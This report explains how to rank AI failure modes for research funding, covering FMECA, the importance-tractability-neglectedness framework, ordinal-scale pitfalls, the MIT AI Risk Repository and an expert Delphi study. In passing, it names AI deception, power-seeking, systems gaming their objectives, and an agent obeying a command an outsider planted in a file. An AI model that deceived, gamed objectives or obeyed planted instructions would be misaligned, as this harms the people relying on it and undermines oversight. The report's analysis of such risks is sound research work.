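# Ranking failure modes by severity, likelihood and tractability when setting research priorities

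## What is ranked, by what criteria and for whom

Ranking failure modes means comparing the ways AI systems could cause harm in order to decide which ones researchers should address first. Philanthropic foundations, government institutes, AI companies and individual researchers all do this in some form.

A funder has a fixed sum for the year and a long list of things that might go wrong. A chatbot could help a poisoner. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, could wipe a hospital's records. Persuasive machine-written text could leave voters worse informed. Poisonings can be measured in deaths, and lost records in money and delayed treatment, but nobody has a good measure of the harm from misinforming voters. The failures also differ in how likely they are and how much research could do about them. The funder has to divide the money without a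 shared unit that covers all of this.

### The terms, on one example

To introduce the vocabulary, suppose 10,000 companies let AI agents write and run code, and occasionally an agent deletes a company's live database.

The deletion is a *failure mode*, meaning a distinct way in which a system or its use can go wrong and cause harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing existential risk from AI, uses nearly the same definition. NASA's engineering procedure *Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* adds that the mode is "independent of the reason for failure". The failure mode here is a deleted database, whether the agent misread its instructions or opened a file in which an outsider had planted a malicious command.

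A *research area* is a line of work that someone could fund, such as work on sandboxes, which confine an agent to a copy of the data. This work would reduce deletions and perhaps some thefts of data, but it would do nothing about agents that write insecure code.

*Severity* is how bad the harm is if the failure happens. Say that most deletions cost a company $100,000 in lost work, and that a few, where the backups go too, cost $5 million. *Likelihood* is the probability that the failure causes harm of a stated severity within a stated period: for each company in each year, let it be 1% for the $100,000 loss and 0.1% for the $5 million loss. *Expected harm* multiplies severity by likelihood and sums over the outcomes:

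0.01 × $100,000 + 0.001 × $5,000,000 = $6,000 per company per year

The rare outcome supplies $5,000 of the $6,000, so a likelihood quoted without its severity would be of little use here.

Across 10,000 companies, this comes to $60 million a year. That is the *importance* of the problem, meaning the harm that solving it would avoid. *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given amount of extra resources would solve. Here we assume that another $5 million a year for sandbox research would remove a tenth of the expected harm. *Neglectedness* is how few resources already go to the problem, and we assume that existing spending is $20 million a year.

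*Marginal value* is the good done by the next unit of money. In the example, $5 million averts $6 million of harm, or $1.20 per dollar. The average value of money already spent can be quite different. If the existing $20 million has cut the yearly loss from $120 million to $60 million, it has averted an average of $3 per dollar, and a funder who relied on that average would overrate the next grant by a factor of 2.5.

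Some authors use "importance", or its near-synonym "scale", to mean severity alone, while others use it to mean severity and likelihood together. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has done both. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, scale depends on the number of people affected, the size of the effect on each and how long it lasts, all of which are aspects of severity. In the more technical *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, one measure of scale is how much a solution would reduce the risk of human extinction. A reduction in risk already includes a probability, so anyone who treats this score as severity and multiplies it by likelihood counts likelihood twice.

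Engineers use different words for the harm a failure could cause and for that harm combined with its likelihood. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines "severity" as the worst potential consequence of a failure, and "criticality" as a combination of consequences and frequency. Koessler and Schuett (2023) note in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that international standards bodies have defined "risk" similarly, as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. This report uses "importance" in the broader sense that includes likelihood, and "severity" for the harm alone.

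### Ordinal scales and measured quantities

The example used dollars and percentages, which can be multiplied. Many rankings use scores instead, and multiplying scores isn't always valid. An *ordinal scale* gives an order but not the distance between its steps.

The Department of Defense's four severity categories are ordinal: they rank failures from most to least severe but don't measure how much worse one category is than the next. Category I, catastrophic, covers failures that may cause death or the loss of an aircraft or ship. Category II covers severe injury or a lost mission, Category III covers minor injury or a delayed mission, and Category IV covers an unscheduled repair.

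For probability, the Department of Defense provided both kinds of scale. Where data on failure rates are missing, the analyst assigns a letter, from A for frequent to E for extremely unlikely. The suggested boundaries are shares of the item's overall probability of failure. Level B runs from 0.10 to 0.20 and level C from 0.01 to 0.10, so B spans a factor of two and C a factor of ten. Two failure modes can both sit in C while one is nearly ten times as probable as the other. Where data exist, the analyst calculates a criticality number for each failure mode within its severity category:

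C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α the fraction of its failures that take this form, β the probability that such a failure produces the stated loss, and t the operating time. If a part fails twice per million hours, 30% of its failures take this form, and half of those cause the loss, its criticality number over 1,000 hours is 0.0003. A part with 0.0006 is twice as critical, but the letter ratings don't allow that kind of comparison. The calculated number is not necessarily based on better evidence, since the standard describes β as the analyst's judgement. Measured quantities differ from ordinal scores in the arithmetic that makes sense on them, and a guess expressed as a probability can still be multiplied.

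The terminology comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales into types in the 1940s. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, illustrates the ordinal type with a questionnaire in which nobody knows whether the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" equals the distance from "agree" to "neutral". *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises the rule Stevens drew from his classification. Length in inches and length in centimetres are equally legitimate, so an analyst should use only statistics that remain valid when one legitimate representation is replaced by another.

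When ordinal scores are averaged, the ranking can depend on the values assigned to each step of the scale. Suppose two reviewers rate the severity of two AI failures from 1 to 5. Both give a data leak a 3, while one gives an agent's unauthorised purchase a 1 and the other gives it a 4. The leak ranks as more severe, with a mean of 3 against 2.5. But if the five steps represent losses of $10,000, $100,000, $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, the mean loss is $1 million for the leak and just over $5 million for the purchase. The order reverses although neither reviewer changed a rating. The same concern applies to the risk priority number, a product of three scores that many engineers use.

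Not all statisticians accept Stevens's rule. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to letting the type of scale dictate the choice of statistics. They argue that people who apply Stevens's typology overlook long-standing criticisms and several decades of progress in data analysis. The reversal in the example holds whichever side is right, because it assumes only that the steps are unequal.

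Some small whole-number scores are logarithms of estimated quantities rather than ordinal scores. 80,000 Hours, for example, rates problems on scales where two extra points always mean ten times as much, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. *Solvability*, its word for tractability, began as a qualitative score. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, it later became the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve. The estimates may still be poor, but the quantities they refer to are clear.

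### Two sources of the practice

Engineers ranked failure modes long before AI risk became a concern. IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* traces the method to US military procurement and the 1949 document MIL-P-1629. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave Apollo engineers a way to find the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and crew danger. The Goddard Space Flight Center has since issued a new handbook on the method (NASA, 2024).

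In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst breaks a system into parts and lists the ways each could fail. The analyst then traces the effects of each failure from the part to the surrounding assembly and the whole system, and assigns a severity category based on the worst consequence. The analyst also notes how an operator would detect the failure and what design change would remove it. Criticality analysis, the "C" in FMECA, adds the probability of each failure mode. Under the 1980 standard, contractors had to give first priority to eliminating catastrophic and critical failure modes.

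The Department excluded software from the scope of that standard, so applying FMEA to AI takes adaptation. Koessler and Schuett cite two attempts at this, but they left out techniques that began in hardware reliability, and FMEA is not among the ten they selected for AI companies. The Department also conceded that such analyses were criticized mainly for doing little to improve designs, because they were often done late or separately from the design work.

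The other source is philanthropy. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that he knew of no established philanthropist who listed all the causes one might support and chose among them explicitly. He proposed doing so by "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". His *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) gave three criteria: humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy". GiveWell later wrote of importance, tractability and crowdedness. The *ITN framework* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a quantitative version in late 2014, in which the three factors multiply to give the good done per extra person or dollar.

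The quantitative version addressed a weakness in the informal one. According to the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, the informal criteria can rank two areas only when one does at least as well as the other on every criterion. If deceptive AI systems look more important but insecure code looks more tractable, the informal criteria cannot rank them.

Neglectedness has no counterpart in FMEA because an engineer is responsible for one system and must deal with its worst failures whoever else is studying them. A philanthropist, however, can leave a problem to others. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that began as GiveWell Labs and then became Open Philanthropy, still uses the three criteria. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates neglectedness by comparing cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer kills about eight times as many people and receives about a hundred times the annual research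 funding.

### Who ranks, and what each needs to know

A philanthropic funder has to decide where additional money would do the most good, usually over several years. Coefficient Giving looks for areas with enough opportunities above its bar for cost-effectiveness, then hires someone to run a fund and makes a multi-year commitment. With experience, it has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to judge a few years ahead. Such a funder can start with a rough ranking of broad areas because specialists choose the grants later.

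A government institute spends public money under a mandate. It may have to cover a danger within that mandate even when foundations and companies already work on it, so neglectedness matters less in its ranking. It also has to defend its priorities to people who don't share a philanthropist's values, so the reasons behind a ranking can matter to it as much as the order itself.

An AI company can't decide whether to release a product from a ranking of its risks alone, because the worst risk on the list may be tolerable, or all of them may be intolerable. Koessler and Schuett accordingly treat *risk evaluation*, the judgement whether a risk is acceptable or needs treatment, as a separate step after analysis. They also consider only techniques that can handle risks to society as well as to the business. A company that ranked failures by its own losses would put a public embarrassment above a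 harm that falls entirely on people outside the company.

Individual researchers each have one career to allocate, so their ranking of problems also depends on their own abilities. 80,000 Hours adds a bonus for personal fit, on the grounds that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. A gap of that size can outweigh a large difference between two problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer researchers a narrower tool, a worksheet for examining how a particular paper might affect existential risk.

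### Lists of harms and lists of research areas

People rank two kinds of things under the same heading. An FMEA ranks failure modes, while Karnofsky ranked causes. He defined a cause partly by the people working on it, who are likely to interact and whose work takes overlapping knowledge to judge. A cause in this sense is much closer to a research area than to a way a system can fail.

Hendrycks and Mazeika list failure modes separately from research areas. They describe eight speculative hazards and failure modes, including the use of AI as a weapon, deception by AI systems and the pursuit of power. They then match four research areas to the terms of a schematic equation, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs only indicate that the terms interact. Robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment makes the hazards inherent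 in a model less frequent and less severe. Systemic safety, which includes work on the malicious use of AI and the quality of collective judgement, affects all three terms.

One research area can address several harms. Anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of unusual behaviour, is part of monitoring, and Hendrycks and Mazeika expect it to help against misuse, systems that game their objectives, unforeseen capabilities and possibly deception. They also warn against requiring every project to show a direct link to some failure mode, because safety culture and competitive pressure contribute to many failures without being the sole cause of any.

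The ranking of failure modes therefore doesn't determine the ranking of research areas. Suppose that one failure mode has an expected harm of 100 units and three others have 30 each. Spending a million dollars on one research area would cut the largest harm by 1%, preventing 1 unit of harm. Spending the same million on another area would cut each of the three smaller harms by 5%, preventing 4.5 units. The second area is the better use of the money, even though it does nothing about the failure mode with the largest expected harm.

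## What counts as one failure mode

The comparison above, between one large harm and three smaller ones, takes the list of failure modes as given. Whoever draws up that list must choose where one failure mode ends and the next begins, and that choice can determine which one ranks first.

Splitting or merging failure modes can change their ranking even when the underlying risks stay the same. Suppose a funder ranks four failure modes by the probability that each causes a catastrophe within ten years: AI-assisted attacks at 12%, loss of control over an AI system at 9%, a collapse of the power grid at 8% and a financial crash at 6%. A colleague then splits attacks into biological, chemical and cyber because they call for different specialists. If the three are equally probable and at most one of them can happen, each gets 4%, and all three drop to the bottom of the list. If someone instead merges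 the grid collapse and the crash into "infrastructure failures", the combined entry gets 14%, again assuming that at most one happens, and ranks first.

*Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on tables that turn likelihood and severity into a priority level, calls this "accident splitting". The Ministry concedes that there is no single correct level at which to list safety issues, so different analysts will set different priorities. One of its example tables puts a catastrophic accident of "occasional" likelihood in class A and one of "remote" likelihood, one step lower, in class B. The class determines which level of management has to approve the risk, so an engineer who splits one occasional catastrophe into several remote ones may need approval only from a less senior manager. An applicant for research money has the opposite incentive, because a problem looks bigger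 when it is defined broadly.

### From 1,725 risks to 24 subdomains

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected published classifications of AI risk and copied their categories into one database. The March 2026 edition, *The AI risk repository* (2026), holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The team kept each framework's own categories and wording, so the same danger can appear many times, and there are fewer distinct dangers than entries. For example, 59% of the documents in the 2025 edition covered the leaking or inferring of private information.

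To reduce the entries to a usable list, the team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six broad areas. One researcher tried to sort 100 of the collected risks into it. Many that didn't fit concerned technical failures of AI systems or attacks on them, so the team added a category for these. It also added entries for competition between developers and failures of governance. Sorting a second batch of 100 led to further changes. The resulting taxonomy had seven domains divided into subdomains, and 87% of the 1,612 risks in the 2025 edition fitted into it.

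The categories changed between versions. An early draft listed lethal autonomous weapons separately, but the final version groups them with malware and biological weapons. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) reported 23 subdomains. A later update, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, added a 24th on risks from several AI systems interacting.

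The 24 subdomains also vary in breadth. One covers cyberattacks and every kind of weapon, while damage to public knowledge is split into three: false information that AI systems produce inadvertently, deliberate disinformation, and the loss of a shared view of reality. This probably affected the ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts which three of the 24 worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, ahead of disinformation at 22.1% and the loss of shared reality at 21.6%. If those last two had been a single entry, and everyone who chose either had chosen it, its share would have been between 22.1% and 43.7%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that broad groupings can hide important distinctions, but they kept them because rating a longer list of risks on several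 scales would have been too much work for the experts.

Slattery and colleagues put each risk in only one subdomain. When a risk fits several, as AI-generated disinformation does, the coder chooses the most relevant. They acknowledge that their domains are not mutually exclusive, although they criticize earlier taxonomies for the same defect. The one-subdomain rule makes sense for a catalogue because it prevents an entry from being counted twice. It doesn't help someone who wants to assign a probability to each subdomain, because it only sorts descriptions, and the events they describe still overlap.

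### Dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks?

The overlap is worst between two subdomains near the top of the experts' severity ranking. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, a system pursuing the wrong goals or an accident. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons if it requires a human to wield AI as a weapon, but they admit that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

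The experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2030, without extra precautions, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The probability of at least one of these catastrophes could therefore be anything from 21.5%, if the second never happens without the first, to 42.5%, if they never happen together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for joint probabilities, but they think catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

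*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a better distinction from safety engineering, separating the hazard (a potential source of harm) from the event and its consequence. In its model of a biological or chemical attack, the AI system's capability is the hazard, the release of the agent is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. On this view, the two subdomains often describe different stages of the same disaster. Ranking them against each other is a bit like ranking petrol in the garage against a house fire. The Ministry of Defence would keep hazards off its matrix, which it applies strictly to accidents, where harm occurs.

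### Four ways to cut a list

The two subdomains overlap because one covers a property of an AI system and the other covers something people do with it. A list could instead follow a single principle, and there are at least four to choose from.

Slattery and colleagues built a separate taxonomy that classifies risks by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the risk was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arose before or after deployment. NASA's definition of a failure mode excludes the reason for the failure, so it does not allow failure modes to be divided by cause.

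One way to distinguish failure modes is by mechanism. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts the failures of AI agents by where they appear in a run: the agent's reasoning, the control of its steps, or its actions through outside tools.

Failure modes can be divided by who is harmed. The nearest example is a grid in which Saeri and colleagues compared their 24 risks across seven kinds of actor, from AI developers to members of the public, and 14 industries. They used it to ask who is vulnerable to each risk, so it supplements a list of failures rather than replacing one.

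*By outcome.* The same study's severity scale covers ten areas of harm, among them physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms.

The table applies the four principles to three ways in which an agent might wipe a hospital's records.

| What happened | Cause | Mechanism | Who is harmed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread its instructions | AI, unintentional | Reasoning | Patients, hospital | Physical harm, financial loss |
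| The agent obeyed a command that an outsider had planted in a file | Human, intentional | Reasoning | Patients, hospital | Physical harm, financial loss |
| The agent decided correctly but ran the deletion tool on the wrong folder | AI, unintentional | Action | Patients, hospital | Physical harm, financial loss |

Sorting by cause separates the planted command from the other two cases, and sorting by mechanism separates the wrong-folder case. Sorting by victim or by outcome puts all three in a single entry, which makes the harm easier to estimate but gives a researcher little idea of what to work on. A filter for planted commands would not help in the wrong-folder case, while backups would help in all three.

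Many taxonomies of agent failures have appeared in the past year, and most classify failures by mechanism or by several principles at once. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies fault types, symptoms and root causes separately. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) combines four principles: who was responsible, what failed, the stage of the work and the capability involved. It draws on 397 failure records from the literature and 1,196 episodes from GitHub. Cemri and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), found 14 failure modes in more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems and grouped them into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failure to check results.

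These lists have an advantage over the repository because they rest at least partly on observed failures. They can also handle overlap differently. In *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, a failed run can have several labels. This avoids a forced choice between labels, but a failure mode's share of the labels can then differ from the share of failed runs it affects. *UniACE* reports the share of labels. For example, suppose 100 runs fail and 40 of them get two labels, making 140 labels. If "output in the wrong format" appears on 42 runs, it affects 42% of the failed runs but makes up only 30% of the labels.

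A funder should be careful about reading such frequencies as a ranking of harms, because *UniACE* classifies only runs in which the agent failed at its task. An agent that finished the job but leaked a customer's data along the way would not be counted. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of its failure modes based on the scope and reversibility of the harm, the agent's autonomy and the chance of noticing in time, but it describes these ratings as illustrative, unvalidated judgements.

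### Failures that act through other failures

Competition between AI developers is one of the repository's 24 subdomains. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines it as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. The race hurts people only indirectly, when a product released too early lets an attacker in or fails in a hospital, and the list already has entries for those failures. The experts still gave competition the same average severity as weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49 out of 5, presumably because they counted the harms it leads to.

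An example shows why the race fits badly in a list of rivals. Suppose three failure modes each have a 6% probability of causing a catastrophe, or 4% without the race, and assume again that at most one happens. The race does no direct harm, so a funder who scored it on direct harm would ignore it. But importance was defined above as the harm that solving a problem would avoid, and ending the race would cut the total probability of catastrophe from 18% to 12%. That gives the race a score of 6 percentage points, the same as each of the three failure modes. Each of the four scores is correct on its own, but they can't be treated as shares of the total risk, because they add up to 24 points and the total is only 18. Some of the same catastrophes could be prevented either by ending the race or by fixing the failure mode it makes more likely, so both get credit for them.

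Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not record interactions between risks or distinguish instrumental risks, such as a poorly trained system, from terminal ones, where harm results. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) puts some of these cases in a separate class called "meta-risks", which do no harm by themselves but combine simple risks or pass them on through a larger system.

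Failures can also make each other worse. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals does 10 units of harm and an epidemic does 50, or 80 if it strikes while hospital systems are down. Each has a 10% probability. An analyst who assesses them separately gets an expected harm of 1 + 5 = 6 units. If they are independent, they coincide 1% of the time, and the extra 30 units add only 0.3 to the expected harm. If a single cause always triggers both, each still has a 10% probability, but the expected harm is 0.1 × (10 + 80) = 9 units.

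*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of risks to civilisation, argues that losses from systemic risk can be added together if each is estimated as it would occur within the interacting system. Estimates made in isolation can miss shared causes and the ways interactions change losses. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sorts the risks of people working with AI into six clusters but warns that failures rarely stay within one. It also argues that isolated technical fixes often miss the underlying causes.

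Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. A list of 24 items has 276 pairs, which a team could discuss in a few weeks, but 2,024 triples. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors take two aspects of a system at a time, such as its capabilities and its domain knowledge, and ask whether together they could lead to harm in a way that neither could alone. For larger combinations, it recommends working from a catalogue of known and imagined threats.

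### From harms to research areas

Even if the failure modes on a list do not overlap, the list ranks harms, whereas a funder has to choose which research to pay for. Saeri and colleagues note that one AI model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard built into the model could reduce all three. They see much less scope for technical safeguards against the concentration of power, and would instead address it through competition policy and other governance changes.

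The step from one list to the other can be written as a sum. Let h be the expected harm from each failure mode, and r the fraction of that harm that a given sum of money, spent on one research area, would remove. The value of spending it there is

V = r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + … + rₙhₙ

A harm ranking gives, at best, the values of h. Setting priorities across 24 failure modes and ten research areas also requires estimating 240 values of r, one for each pair.

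This calculation solves the splitting problem. A project that removes a tenth of a 12% risk reduces total risk by 1.2 percentage points, and the result is the same if an analyst divides the risk into three of 4% and the project removes a tenth of each. Overlapping categories still cause double counting. If biological weapons account for 4 points of risk and an analyst includes them under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, a project that halves the danger will appear to remove 4 points when it removes only 2.

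Published attempts to connect harms with research do much less than this. Hendrycks and Mazeika, as described earlier, matched four research areas to the terms of a schematic risk equation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the risks and remedies in AI safety papers with those in AI ethics papers. For example, only the safety papers cover work on the internal mechanisms of models, while the ethics papers give much more attention to effects on labour and the environment. The comparison shows where the two research communities could cooperate, but it doesn't match each research area to the failures it would reduce.

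Chin comes closer because he attaches measures to features that many failure modes may share, which suits the way research areas work. He describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether it involves one AI agent or several, and whether it spreads to people outside the activity. He then lists measures for many of the possible values of these dimensions. For intentional misuse, for example, he lists checks on customers' identities and stronger security for models, and for risks from several agents, he lists maps of how the agents interact. But he doesn't estimate how much harm each measure would remove, so his lists show only which values of r might be above zero, not how large they are.

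## Severity: putting different harms on one scale

To fill in the values of h, an analyst has to express very different harms in one unit. Deaths and financial losses can be counted, but it isn't obvious how many deaths would be as bad as a rigged election. The usual solution is a rubric, a table that describes what counts as minor, severe or catastrophic for each kind of harm. Harms on the same row get the same score, so whoever writes the rubric decides how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another.

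Saeri and colleagues used such a rubric in their Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The 272 experts came from 37 countries and from universities, companies, governments and civil society, although 79% were in Europe or North America. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research or policy on AI risk. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

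In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw how the others had answered, read the anonymous reasons and could change their ratings. They could revise again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity. The points showed how likely the expert thought each level of harm was by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions against AI risks. A second set of ratings, relevant to tractability, assumed some precautions. The rubric covered ten kinds of harm. Five columns dealt with injury and death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five dealt with privacy, democratic norms, human and civil rights, unequal treatment, and toxic or malicious content. The table shows four of the ten in shortened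 form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
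| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy | Total surveillance state |

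Many risks can cause several kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told the experts to rate these risks at the highest level that any of the harms reached. A risk that would do severe harm in all ten columns therefore gets the same rating as one that would do severe harm in a single column.

The team then calculated a mean severity for each risk by multiplying each level's number by its probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the five levels:

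0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

These five risks had the highest means. The intervals in the last column show how much the means might change with a different sample of experts.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
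| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. A risk reached the catastrophic level if it met the description in any one of the ten columns. A loss of $100 billion with no deaths was enough, so the finding does not mean that each of these risks has a 10% chance of causing a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level, and they warn that small changes to the rubric could move some risks across it. The percentages are averages of personal judgements from a group that tends to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than trained forecasters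 do.

### Similar averages, different chances of catastrophe

The five means differ by only 0.05 points, while the probabilities of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. The means are this close because the scale puts a catastrophe only one point above a severe harm, however much worse the catastrophe is.

Suppose one risk has a 50% probability of substantial harm and a 50% probability of severe harm. Another has a 75% probability of substantial harm and a 25% probability of catastrophe. Both have a mean severity of 3.5. Assume typical losses of $10 million for substantial harm, $1 billion for severe harm and $1 trillion for catastrophe, all within the rubric's bands. The first risk then has an expected loss of $505 million and the second about $250 billion, almost 500 times as much.

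Mean severity is a poor stand-in for expected harm because it averages ordinal scores, which rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyzes severity ratings for past AI incidents on a related MIT scale, also treats the ratings as ordinal.

The choice of measure changes which risks make the top five. If all catastrophes are equally harmful, and far more harmful than anything on the lower levels, then expected harm is almost proportional to the probability of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities would then have about 1.7 times the expected harm of false information. Some risks outside the top five would also rank above false information, because the study's figures imply a probability of catastrophe of roughly 17% for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones and about 14% for failures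 of governance, compared with 12.8% for false information.

Even the probability of catastrophe is a coarse measure, because the top level has no upper limit. An attack that kills 1.1 million people and the extinction of humanity both score 5. Severe physical harm is almost as broad, ranging from about a hundred deaths to a million.

Averages also hide disagreement between experts. A mean of 20% could come from a panel where everyone said 20%, or one where half said 2% and half said 38%. In the second case, a funder would have good reason to pay first for research into who is right. Saeri and colleagues found that experts' typical scores clustered around "substantial", but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe diverged sharply. Disagreement was greater for dangerous capabilities, misaligned AI, concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, none of which has a historical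 record to estimate from.

### Dollars per life

A severity level with thresholds in both deaths and money implies an exchange rate between them. In the Delphi study, the catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research. An area counted as important if solving its core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of "severe harm", which they defined as the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. These thresholds equate one life with $100 million, a thousand times the rate in the Delphi study.

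| Threshold | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied dollars per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, start of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, start of level 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, start of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, severe harm | 100 | $10 billion | $100 million |

The rates in the last column are calculated from the thresholds, assuming that the "casualties" on level 3 are deaths. Neither team published such rates, and both joined their thresholds with "or" without presenting them as equivalent. Someone can believe that a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are both "catastrophic" without believing that they are equally bad. O'Brien and colleagues wanted concrete thresholds that experts from different backgrounds could use, and they point to nuclear regulation,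 where safety goals also include numerical targets for the risk of death.

The implied rates still affect rankings, because they determine which harms reach a threshold first. On the Delphi rubric, a financial crash that costs $200 billion and kills nobody would be catastrophic, while a poisoning that kills 10,000 people and does little economic damage would only be severe. The thresholds of O'Brien and colleagues reverse that order, even though the facts are the same, because the poisoning is 100 times the threshold for deaths and the crash is only 20 times the threshold for money.

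O'Brien and colleagues' definition only separates severe harm from everything smaller, so a disaster with 101 deaths and one with a billion fall into the same class. This suits a survey about research areas, where respondents might find a finer scale too demanding, but it means readers can learn little about the worst outcomes in particular from "importance" in the results.

### The missing $90 billion and other problems with money

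The financial column of the Delphi rubric has a gap. Severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. The column for property damage has the same gap.

Saeri and colleagues left the gap below the catastrophic level on purpose. In their first draft, that level began at $10 billion, which would have implied a value of only $10,000 a life. Six experts tested the draft, explaining their reasoning as they filled it in, and found the threshold too low. Some risks, including cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, in line with other research on global catastrophes. They didn't add a sixth level to fill the gap because they judged that it would burden the experts without adding much precision.

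The gap could matter a good deal for some risks. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% probability that AI-assisted fraud will cost $50 billion, with smaller losses otherwise. Rounding that loss down gives fraud a 0% probability of catastrophe, and rounding it up gives 20%. The choice changes the mean severity by 0.2 points, which is four times the difference between the first- and fifth-ranked risks.

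It is also unclear how to add up losses over time. One panellist expected it would be hard to keep the harm from biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. That is $100 billion over the five years of the survey, which makes ordinary discrimination in hiring, insurance and lending a catastrophe even though no single decision costs much. A panellist who thought of catastrophes as single events would have rated the same harm much lower.

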